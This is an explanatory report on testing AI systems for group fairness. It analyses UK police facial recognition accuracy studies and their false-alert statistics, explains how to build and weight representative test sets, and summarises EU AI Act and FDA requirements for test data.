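At a setting of 0.56, the software falsely matched 20% of the Black participants at least once and 2% of the White ones, a statistically significant difference. At 0.60, the default, Mansfield found no significant imbalance. A second run at 0.60, with looser settings for detecting faces, produced 12 false alerts from seven people, four Asian and three Black. The report's headline estimate, a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000, is based on those 12 alerts.

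Mansfield also estimated the rates for watchlists that match the people each force arrests, using searches with still photographs. At a threshold of 0.56, a London list of 10,000 gave a false alert rate of 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for White men. On a South Wales list of 1,000, White men had the highest rate of any group, at 1 in 32,000, and Black women's rate was below 1 in 100,000. Black women's rate was more than 100 times lower on the South Wales list, but the list's length explains only a factor of ten, and the rest comes from its make-up. Both figures for White men depend on a single participant, so the reversal in ranking is only suggestive, but a group's ranking on a balanced watchlist may not hold on a real one.

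### Too few false alerts to compare

Mansfield judged the system equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above, and recommended that police use those thresholds where possible. *Does LFR Have a Racial Bias?*, published by the trade publication ID Tech Wire, treated the study as evidence that racial bias could be "even eliminated". But the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the study had confirmed race and sex biases and left the police to choose settings that would mitigate them. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, Mansfield told MPs in May 2023 that the system showed a bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds", but that the police didn't appear to use those.

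This leaves open whether the bias disappears at higher thresholds or the false alerts just become too rare to show it. At a threshold of 0.64 there were no false alerts, which Mansfield counted as equal performance. But if each person has a probability r of being falsely matched during the test, the chance that none of n people is falsely matched is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 400 people, that chance is still 5% when r is 0.75%, so seeing no false alerts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n.

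The limits for each group are looser, at about 2.7% for the 111 Black participants and 1.7% for the 170 White ones. If the true rates were 2% and zero, the test would still have had about an 11% chance of finding no false alerts among the Black participants. (These rates apply to about ten passes against 178,000 photographs. The risk from one pass against an ordinary watchlist is far lower.)

Like repeated photographs of one person, the 4,000 passes are not independent, and both false alerts at 0.62 came from the same participant.

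Mansfield's criteria make this problem worse. A system could qualify as equitable if the groups' results were identical, if the differences were not statistically significant, or if they made no practical difference. Under the second criterion, a smaller test is easier to pass, because even a large disparity won't be significant if there are few false alerts.

The result at 0.60 is also less reassuring than it sounds. None of the seven people falsely matched in the second run was White, although White people made 45% of the passes. If everyone had been equally likely to be falsely matched, this would have happened by chance about 1.5% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pattern was picked out after the results were known. Mansfield doesn't report a p-value for the comparison.

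### A second product on the same data

The National Physical Laboratory later used the same video and photographs to test the software that Essex Police use, which is made by another company, Corsight. The results are in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Corsight's thresholds are on a different scale from NeoFace's.

| Threshold | False alerts | People falsely matched | Rate, Asian | Rate, Black | Rate, White | Significant ethnic difference? |
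|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.00% | 0.18% | 0.00% | No |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.00% | No |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0.00% | Yes |
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% | Yes |

Black participants were 28% of the group. The published rates imply that they triggered 39 of the 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, 19 of the 21 at 50, and 6 of the 7 at 55. Their share hardly changes as the threshold rises, but the total number of people falsely matched drops from 27 to three. One Black woman triggered five of the seven alerts at 55. Two of the three people falsely matched at that threshold were Black, and no sensible test could have found a significant difference with so few people, because even with equal risks, at least two of the three would be Black about 19% of the time.

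So the change from "significant" at 50 to "not significant" at 55 is not evidence that the disparity went away, though three people are too few to show that it persists.

The laboratory's verdict also depends on the length of the watchlist. National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. At a threshold of 50, Black women's estimated rate is 1 in 375 with a list of 18,000, which the laboratory calls "not equitable". With a list of 1,800, the estimated rate is 1 in 3,700, which it calls equitable, although the ratio between the groups is the same. Scaling the results at a threshold of 55 in the same way gives Black women a rate of 1 in 1,200 with the longer list. That barely meets the guidance, and its standard error is as large as the estimate.

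These estimates adjust only for watchlist length, so they assume that a third of the people on the real watchlist are Black, a third Asian and a third White. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that the force doesn't normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, which makes it difficult to correct for their make-up.

### The Cambridge field test

Essex Police also commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge, in which 188 actors walked past its cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than people from other ethnic groups. In the laboratory's test, Black men also had the highest recognition rate, at 94%, and White men the lowest, at 86%, but the differences between groups were not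 significant.

False alerts were rare at Cambridge too, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, while only a quarter of the actors were. The Cambridge researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If Black actors had been as likely to be misidentified as the others, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results, then asked the police service's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, to interpret both studies. Taylor advised against thresholds below 50 outside exceptional circumstances, and against thresholds above 55 because the system would miss a larger number of dangerous offenders. The system would identify 1.7% more people if the threshold were lowered to 51, but Taylor thought this might not justify the extra false alerts. The force resumed deployments with the threshold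 at 55.

Essex Police say that neither study found evidence that the software "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifies people. The claim is wrong about disproportion, because the laboratory found a significant ethnic difference at 50 and the Cambridge study's result was four out of six. The force could more accurately have said that false alerts were rare and that the laboratory found no significant difference at 55.

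The system's recognition rate also differed between the two tests. At a threshold of 55, it recognised 89% of the people it was meant to find in the laboratory's test but 50.7% in Chelmsford, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. One possible reason is that the laboratory's watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video. Mansfield had warned that recent photographs were likely to give better recognition than older ones.

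### Searches of still photographs

Police also use face recognition after an event, to search for a suspect's photograph in a database. In the 2022 test, NeoFace put the right person first in every such search, but the participants' photographs were mostly clear. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the same dataset to test Cognitec's software, which searches the Police National Database. The Home Office's summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, acknowledges that the software is biased and says the department has asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

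The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. They also found that some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead and needed further checks.

### False alerts on the street

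From September 2024 to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers spoke to six of the ten for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four. Big Brother Watch called the proportion of Black people "disturbing". The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

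Whether eight out of ten is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If 25% were, and everyone had the same risk at each scan, eight or more of the ten false alerts would go to Black people only about once in 2,400 times. This would happen 1.2% of the time if 40% were Black, and 5.5% of the time if half were. The Met's statement is therefore hard to defend unless nearly half of the people scanned were Black.

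The small sample makes the size of the imbalance uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for Black people's long-run share of false alerts runs from 44% to 97%. The count also can't show whether the software, the make-up of the watchlist or both caused the imbalance.

At the 2022 test's rate of 1 in 6,000, three million scans would produce about 500 false alerts, far more than the ten reported. A higher threshold or shorter watchlists could explain much of the gap. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports a similarly low 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year".

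Other forces have published even smaller counts. After Essex Police resumed using live face recognition, the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false alert, according to a company announcement cited in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The true rate of false alerts could still be as high as about 1 in 118,000, which is above the Met's 1 in 300,000, so the result doesn't show that the Essex system is more accurate. If 5% of those faces belonged to one ethnic group, the group's rate could be as high as 1 in 5,900. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police scanned more than 500,000 faces on London's railways and had one false match, which is too few to show any pattern by ethnicity.

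Sussex Police went further and called the technology "100 percent" accurate. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the force had received 61 alerts in three months, none of them false. By the same calculation as before, up to about 5% of alerts could be false in the long run. The figure also excludes anyone on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

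To compare groups properly, a force would need to know how many people from each group its cameras scanned. The Met immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who aren't wanted, so those numbers would have to come from another source, such as counting a sample of passers-by at each location.

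## Building a test set that represents the intended population

A developer who knows the population a model will be used on can test enough people from every group and still get correct results for the population as a whole. To do this, the developer samples small groups at a higher rate than large ones, records each person's chance of selection, and weights the results to restore the real proportions.

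### Naming the use and the population

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody should call a prediction model "validated" without saying for whom. Their example is T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester that predicts whether emergency patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. If a hospital in Manchester wants to use it, researchers should test it on a representative sample of that hospital's patients. A hospital in London would need a separate test on its own patients. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but those results offer little evidence of how well it would work at either hospital.

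Hospitals differ in who their patients are, how often those patients have the disease, and how strongly symptoms and risk factors predict it. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, for example, evaluates a tool that predicts whether people will come to depend on others for daily activities. Its developers built it on data from American military veterans. It performed worse for nursing-home patients, and some versions did only modestly better than chance over the longer time periods. Adapting the tool to local data recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

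Sperrin and colleagues think that testing a model on another institution's data is sometimes unnecessary, though researchers often treat it as the gold standard. If a model was built from a large set of Hospital A's own records, Hospital A learns more from a careful test on held-back records than from a test on data from elsewhere. Testing a model separately at every hospital in a country would be expensive, so for a national launch they suggest testing it at many hospitals and measuring how much the results vary. If the results vary little, a hospital outside the study can have some confidence in the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that performance will always vary between places and over time, so validation is never finished.

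The target population may also be narrower than the general public. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and weighted the answers to match AI users rather than all adults. It estimated the makeup of that group by combining census counts for each age and education group with rates of AI use. For example, if 30% of adults are young, and 60% of young adults and 30% of older adults use AI, then young adults make up about 46% of users. A developer testing an AI assistant for fairness would want young adults to make up 46% of the test set, not 30%.

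### Choosing the traits that must match

No test set can match its population in every respect. Two sexes, five age bands, four ethnic groups and three types of clinic already make 120 combinations. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard point out that the idea of a sample as a miniature population fails for this reason, especially when the sample is small.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, call a trait a "prediction error modifier" if the model's average error varies with it. A test set needs to match the intended population on these traits. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older ones. Its error rate is 7% on a test set in which a fifth of patients are older, but 10% in a population in which half are. The share of left-handed patients wouldn't matter unless the model made more mistakes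 on them.

Before testing, a developer has to guess which traits these are. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends asking an expert in the field, who might suggest traits like region, type of transaction or user profile. The developer then finds the real share of each stratum (a category or combination of traits) and selects cases at random within it.

### Finding people and selecting them by chance

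The next step is to find a sampling frame, which a United Nations chapter on household surveys defines as the source materials from which the sample is selected. According to the chapter, faulty frames are a common reason that surveys miss members of important subgroups. A clinic might use its appointment list, and a chatbot company might use its log of conversations. Nobody has a list of the people who will walk past a street camera, so a police force would have to sample times and places instead.

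People should be selected at random from the frame, each with a known chance of being chosen. According to survey guidelines from the University of Michigan, other samples carry an extremely high risk of bias and provide no way to measure it. Nonrandom samples are a common problem with deployed AI systems, because the conversations that reach human graders are often those that drew a complaint or an automatic flag.

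Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show how an unrepresentative sample can bias an evaluation. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated their own conversations with language models, so the true average satisfaction was known. They then drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, and analysed them as if they were random. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals but did not reduce the bias, so the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. If a tester knows that rejected responses were twice as likely to be selected, giving them half the weight removes this bias.

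Sampling several patients at each of a few clinics is cheaper than sampling patients across a whole country, but patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other, which makes estimates less precise. Kalton, Brick and Lê give a formula for this loss of precision in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*. If a tester selects b patients from each clinic and the correlation between patients at the same clinic is ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (b − 1)ρ times that of a simple random sample of the same size. With 20 patients from each of 50 clinics and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 1.95 times as large, so the 1,000 patients give about as much information as 513 chosen independently.

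### Oversampling small groups and weighting back

Suppose a health service has 95,000 patients in group A and 5,000 in group B, and can test a referral model on 2,000 of them. A proportional sample would include only 100 people from group B, so the tester instead selects 1,000 people at random from each group.

Each person in group A then has a 1-in-95 chance of selection and each person in group B a 1-in-5 chance. Each person's weight is the inverse of that chance, so a tested person from group A represents 95 patients and one from group B represents five. Dividing by the average weight of 50 gives the more convenient weights of 1.9 and 0.1. If the model is wrong about 11% of group A and 16% of group B, its error rate is 13.5% without weights and 11.25% with them, and the weighted rate is the correct one for the health service's patients.

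Unequal weights make the overall estimate less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

Here the sum of the weights is 2,000 and the sum of their squares is 1,000 × 1.9² + 1,000 × 0.1² = 3,620. The effective sample size is therefore 4,000,000 / 3,620, or about 1,105.

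The loss affects only estimates for the whole population. Everyone within a group has the same weight, so the estimated error rate for group B keeps the full precision of a 1,000-person sample. The table compares this design with two others, using Kish's formula for the overall standard errors.

| People tested, A and B | Weights, A and B | Effective sample size | Standard error, all patients | Standard error, group B |
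|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 and 100 | 1 and 1 | 2,000 | 0.71 points | 3.67 points |
| 1,600 and 400 | 1.19 and 0.25 | 1,753 | 0.75 points | 1.83 points |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1.9 and 0.1 | 1,105 | 0.95 points | 1.16 points |

Testing 400 people from group B halves that group's standard error and makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. Kalton and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for surveys that need both national and regional results.

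Kish's formula assumes that the measured quantity varies equally within every group, and it can be far off otherwise. Kalton and colleagues describe a survey of 1,000 people from each of two regions, which hold 80% and 20% of a country's population. The formula gives an effective sample size of 1,471. But if 5% of people in the large region and 50% in the small one have the measured trait, the sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 3,000. The extra people from the small region are especially useful because rates near 50% are harder to estimate.

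Spencer (2000) notes in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* that Kish's formula is justified when the weights are unrelated to what the survey measures, but that an unweighted average would then do at least as well. Spencer provides a correction for when the weights and measurements are related. A tester can use Kish's formula to plan a test and then calculate the standard error from the actual results.

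Real samples need further adjustments. If only half of the people selected from group B agree to take part, Kalton and colleagues' method doubles the weight of those who do. This removes the bias only if the people who refused resemble those who agreed. Testers can also use raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches known totals for age, sex and region separately. Raking doesn't require a cell for each of the 120 combinations, but it may leave some combinations in the wrong proportions. If a few people end up with very large weights, Kalton and colleagues suggest merging categories or capping the weights.

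### Stretching a small number of labels

Labeling a test case can cost far more than running the model on it, particularly if it takes a doctor or a human grader. Kawano and colleagues recommend two methods that get more from a limited number of labels.

One method uses a small set of human grades to correct a model's predictions. Suppose an AI judge rates 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 Spanish conversations as satisfactory. Human graders check a random 200 of them and find that the judge's satisfactory rate is five percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 75%. The correction removes any consistent error in the judge, and if the judge is reasonably accurate, the estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 human grades alone.

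The second method, smoothing, takes a weighted average of a group's own result and a prediction based on the other groups' results. The weight on the group's own result is σ² / (σ² + d), where σ² is the variance in true performance between groups, after allowing for known differences, and d is the sampling variance of the group's estimate. Suppose a small group has a measured error rate of 20% with a standard error of eight points, the prediction from the other groups is 10%, and σ is four points. The weight is 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2, so the smoothed estimate is 12%.

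In two datasets where the researchers knew every outcome, these methods gave more accurate estimates than using each category's labels alone. But the categories were things like types of task, and smoothing is riskier in a fairness test because it pulls a small group's result towards everyone else's. If the model fails 20% of that group, the smoothed figure hides most of the problem. A tester who uses smoothing should also publish the unsmoothed estimate.

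### Recovering real rates from an outcome-balanced set

Weights can also restore the real base rates. Suppose the health service's test set has 500 sick and 500 healthy people from each group, but the true base rates are 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The model refers 80% of sick people in group A and 70% in group B, and 10% of healthy people in both. The tester gives sick and healthy people weights of 0.2 and 1.8 in group A, and 0.6 and 1.4 in group B. The weighted test set then gives the same referral rate for each group as putting that group's real base rate into the selection-rate formula.

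| | A, balanced | B, balanced | A, real mix | B, real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 45% | 40% | 17% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 88% | 47% | 75% |
| Error rate | 15% | 20% | 11% | 16% |

The model refers slightly more of group A than of group B on the balanced set. Among the health service's patients, it refers far more of group B, and more than half of its referrals from group A are mistaken.

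In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) explain that this calculation assumes sick people in each group of the test set resemble sick people in the same group of the target population, and likewise for healthy people. Each group's true and false positive rates are then the same in both. They also prove that if a useful model selects two groups at equal rates, a change in the groups' base rates will make the selection rates unequal, unless the two base rates change in exactly the right ratio.

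In their experiments on artificial data, the gap in error rates stayed near three percentage points as base rates changed, while the gap in selection rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. But they generated the data so that the assumption held. In practice, error rates can change from one hospital to the next, as they did for one of Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray models. If the sick people in a test set mostly have severe cases, the calculation will overestimate how many ordinary cases the model detects.

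### Estimating performance without new outcomes

A health service considering a model developed elsewhere may know its patients' ages and symptoms but not yet which of them have the disease. Steingrimsson and colleagues show how to estimate the model's performance on these patients by reweighting test results from the original population.

The tester pools records from both populations and uses each person's traits to estimate the odds that the person comes from the new population. The tester then weights each original test result by those odds. Suppose the original sample has 80 people under 60 and 20 who are older, while the new sample has 50 of each. The weights are 50/80 = 0.625 for younger people and 50/20 = 2.5 for older people. With the earlier error rates of 5% for younger people and 15% for older people, the estimated overall error rate rises from 7% to 10%.

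The method doesn't require an accurate model, but it needs two assumptions. People with the same recorded traits must have the same pattern of outcomes in both populations, and every kind of person in the new population must have some chance of appearing in the original data.

Asiaee and Aryan make a different assumption, and the two methods can give different answers. If a disease is more common in the new population because people there are older, matching on age makes more sense. If it is more common because an infection is spreading, and the model works from symptoms, it is more plausible that sick people have the same symptoms as before and only their number has changed.

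Other methods relax what the tester has to know:

- *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) constructs weights from published summaries of the new population, such as averages, when individual records are unavailable. It also provides a test of whether the model for the weights fits.
- *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) estimates sensitivity (the true positive rate), specificity (one minus the false positive rate) and AUROC in a target population. One version combines weights with a model of the outcome, and with enough data it is correct if either of the two is correct.
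- *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) reweights a small, selectively labelled set of recordings to resemble the full set from deployment.
- *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a second model to predict performance from differences between a model's training data and the new, unlabelled data.

The last of these predicts one figure for a whole dataset. To assess fairness, a tester would have to apply it to each group separately, and would still need some labelled cases to check whether its predictions were equally accurate for every group.

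### Gaps that a perfect test set still shows

Pfohl and colleagues argue that even when a test set is large, correctly labeled and matched to the population, a difference in performance between groups is weak evidence of a defective model, because the best possible predictor usually performs differently for different groups too.

A blood test might give low, middle and high results, which mean a 10%, 30% and 90% chance of disease in both group A and group B. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "healthy" for low and middle results and "sick" for high ones. It is wrong 10% of the time for low and high results, and 30% of the time for middle ones. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B get middle results, the error rates are 14% for A and 22% for B. No model that uses only the blood test and the person's group can have a lower error rate for either group.

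Pfohl and colleagues classify such gaps by whether the recorded traits cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, or the outcome causes the traits, as an infection causes a fever. In either case, groups can differ in two simple ways or in both at once. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Case | What differs between groups | Example | What accounts for the gap if the model doesn't use group membership |
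|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The traits, but not the risk that goes with them | One group smokes more | The traits |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same traits | One group also breathes polluted air, which nobody recorded | Neither traits nor outcomes alone |
| Label shift | The base rate, but not the symptoms | One group has more infections | The true outcomes |
| Presentation shift | The symptoms, but not the base rate | A rash is harder to see on darker skin | Neither traits nor outcomes alone |

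The best possible model automatically has equal true and false positive rates across groups only under label shift, and only if it doesn't use group membership. Unequal error rates should be expected in the other cases. If the best model does use group membership, differences in predicted risk explain its performance gaps in every case.

To check whether a particular difference accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the entire population to resemble one group. They choose a variable V, such as the recorded traits, and weight everyone so that V has the same distribution as in group a. If M_a is the model's performance on this weighted population, the comparison is

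T_a = performance in group a − M_a.

In the blood-test example, weighting the population so that 60% of people have middle results gives an error rate of 22%. This equals group B's rate, so T_B is zero and the mix of test results accounts for the whole difference.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show whether the model is any good. Suppose a badly fitted model classifies everyone with a middle result as sick and is wrong about 70% of them. The error rates rise to 22% in group A and 46% in group B. The gap triples from eight points to 24, and a better model would avoid the extra 16. But the reweighted population also has an error rate of 46%, so T_B is still zero. The model may even fit badly because its training data included too few people from group B, the group with the most middle results.

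A related problem arises when groups barely overlap. The reweighted population includes the group itself, so if everyone with certain traits belongs to group B, the method compares group B with itself. T_B is then close to zero no matter how badly the model performs. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using T_a alongside ordinary disaggregated results. Training a better model, or a separate one for each group, is a more direct way to find avoidable errors.

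They also tried the method on Californian census data, comparing six racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. In the first, models predicted which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000. The base rate ranged from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for White people. In the second, models predicted which of about 730,000 people with low incomes had public health insurance, and the base rate ranged from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people.

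In the income task, traits such as occupation, education and working hours accounted for much of the difference in performance, and adding race or ethnicity as an input helped only slightly. In the insurance task, the recorded traits generally did not account for the differences, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Presumably, some factor missing from the census data affects who has public insurance and differs between groups. The same gap in accuracy would therefore call for different responses in the two tasks.

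Even this study didn't use a fully representative test set. The census bureau supplies a weight for each person, but Pfohl and colleagues left the weights out, as is usual for these tasks. They note that their results may not represent the underlying populations.

A gap affects patients whether or not a better model could close it. If the blood test is the limiting factor, the remedy may be a more informative test for people with middle results.

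### What weights cannot repair

Weighting can correct a test set's proportions only for traits that somebody recorded. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of group B patients who work days and 30% of those who work nights. Night workers are 40% of the group, but only 10% of those who came in for testing. The measured error rate for group B is then 12%, while the true rate is 18%. Weighting by group leaves the 12% unchanged, and if nobody asked about working hours, the data can't reveal the problem. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) warns that developers may learn which subgroups matter only after a model is in use.

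Weights also cannot represent people who are missing from the sample altogether. If a fifth of group B never registers with a doctor, a sample of patient records includes no data on them. A model that is wrong about 10% of the group's registered members could have an error rate for the whole group anywhere from 8%, if it is right about everyone missing, to 28%, if it is wrong about all of them. The tester can find these people by other means or state that the results apply only to registered patients.

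The problem is harder when a person's chance of being in the data depends on both group and outcome. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, healthy people had an 80% chance of inclusion in either group, but sick people had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. If half of each group were sick, the base rates in the data would be 38% and 24%. A model that fits such data well will underestimate risk in both groups, but more in the second. A tester who knew the inclusion rates could correct for this. Without them, the tester can't rely on either disaggregated results or T_a.

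Weights also don't correct wrong labels, so they don't answer the fair-world objection. If experts can establish the right answers, they can re-examine a random part of the sample, and the tester can correct the rest in the same way as the AI judge's ratings. More sampling won't settle a dispute about what the right answer should be.

### Rechecking after deployment

Sperrin and colleagues point out that testing always comes before use, so the test population always predates the real one. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the two can come to differ. Hospitals change how they record diagnoses, and a model may be used on a different kind of patient. A successful model can also become less accurate because the patients it flags get better treatment and no longer have the outcome it predicted.

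A change in group sizes is the simplest to deal with. If group B grows from 5% to 10% of the health service's patients, the tester can keep the same 2,000 people and change the weights from 1.9 and 0.1 to 1.8 and 0.2. The estimated error rate then rises from 11.25% to 11.5%.

Changes in base rates are harder to see, because the true outcomes arrive late or never. Asiaee and Aryan suggest estimating them from unlabelled data. In the simplest version, the tester rearranges the selection-rate formula:

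base rate = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the model's referral rate for group B rises from 28% to 34%. If its true positive rate is still 70% and its false positive rate is still 10%, the base rate must have risen from 30% to 40%. But the referral rate would rise by the same amount if the base rate stayed at 30% and the false positive rate rose to nearly 19%, perhaps because of a new type of equipment. The referral rate alone can't show whether the condition has become more common or the model has become less accurate.

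*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) gives an example of this danger. The researchers used a standard method to estimate the frequency of tumour subtypes from unlabelled predictions. In two datasets, it estimated that one subtype made up 7% to 8% of cases, when the true figure was zero.

The health service therefore needs some new labels, again from a random sample. Kawano and colleagues cite Pinterest, which monitors its traffic with estimates of this kind. A clinic's sample has to include patients the model did not refer, because specialists see only referred patients and would never discover a missed case. At the original rates, 720 of every 1,000 people in group B get no referral, and 90 of those 720 are sick. Examining 400 of the unreferred people at random would find about 50 missed cases, enough for a rough estimate of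 the miss rate. If that rate has risen, Sperrin and colleagues advise updating the model for the new period and then validating it again.

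## What laws and regulators require of test data

Laws and regulators differ on whom a test set must represent. The European Union's AI Act refers to the people on whom a system is intended to be used, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the patients a device is meant for. New York City's hiring rules refer to past applicants, who may have applied to other companies. None of the three prohibits balanced test sets altogether.

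| | EU AI Act | FDA device guidance | New York City hiring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population to represent | People on whom the system is intended to be used | Patients for whom the device is intended | Past applicants, from one or more employers |
| Could a balanced set pass? | Possibly, since the Act sets no proportions | For some measures | Yes, if there is too little historical data |
| Legal force | Binding, but not yet applicable | Recommendations | Binding since July 2023 |

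### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended rules for the data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups on whom the system will be used. Paragraph 4 requires developers to consider the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires.

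The article doesn't define "sufficiently representative". It could mean that the data must match the population's real proportions, or only that they must cover every relevant group. The reference to the setting of use favours the first reading, but a developer could argue that equal group sizes are "appropriate" for comparing error rates. A test set that oversamples small groups and then weights them back to their real proportions should satisfy either reading.

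An outcome-balanced test set is harder to defend because its base rates differ from those of the intended population. However, paragraph 3 lets developers meet its requirements through a combination of data sets. A developer could train a model on 98,000 records that match a clinic's patients and test it on 2,000 outcome-balanced ones. The test records would be 2% of the total, so the combined data would still closely resemble the clinic's patients. If regulators accept that argument, the developer could comply without ever measuring the gap in referrals that patients will experience. The provision would also allow testing on both a balanced set and a representative one, which would be a better use of it.

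Paragraph 2 requires developers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. But it does not specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so two developers could examine the same data differently and reach different conclusions.

The EU AI Act also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A company that tests a hiring model on managers' past decisions would have to say whether those decisions measure who was hired or who was qualified. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that labels should also be sufficiently representative. Neither provision tells developers how to correct labels that record past discrimination.

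### Dates and exemptions

Developers do not yet have to comply with Article 10. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment.
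- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The amending regulation's preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. Those standards may partly define "sufficiently representative". Until the rules apply, there can be no evidence of how well developers comply with them.

Many existing systems will also be exempt. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, Article 10 will apply to it only if the company later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

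### Using sensitive data to check for bias

To compare ethnic groups, a tester must know or estimate people's ethnicity. But EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age.

The new Article 4a replaces an exception formerly in Article 10. It lets developers of high-risk systems use special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and record why they needed it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

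The 2026 amendments extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but did not require them to run such checks. The preamble says that the permission should already apply, so that developers of high-risk systems can prepare for the later deadlines.

The conditions protect privacy, but they may make some tests harder. A health service that deletes its patients' ethnicity data after one test can't use that data to update the weights when the population changes. The ban on access by other parties may complicate outside audits. The exception for high-risk systems refers to the bias checks in paragraph 2 of Article 10, not to the representativeness requirement in paragraph 3. A developer who wants ethnicity data only to show that a test set matches the population may therefore need another legal basis.

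### FDA guidance on medical devices

The FDA decides whether companies can sell many kinds of medical device in the United States. Its guidance documents are recommendations, and companies can use other methods that satisfy the law. The most relevant is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the FDA issued as a draft in January 2025. A final version may have since replaced it. The draft recommends that test data represent the intended-use population, meaning the patients for whom the device is intended, and that developers report results for subgroups such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

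Two older guidance documents are final. The first, from 2017, encourages companies running device studies to enrol people who reflect the intended population, and to check whether results differ by age, race or ethnicity. The second, issued in 2012 and revised in 2022, covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It allows companies to enrich a test set with patients who have the disease, since a random sample might include very few.

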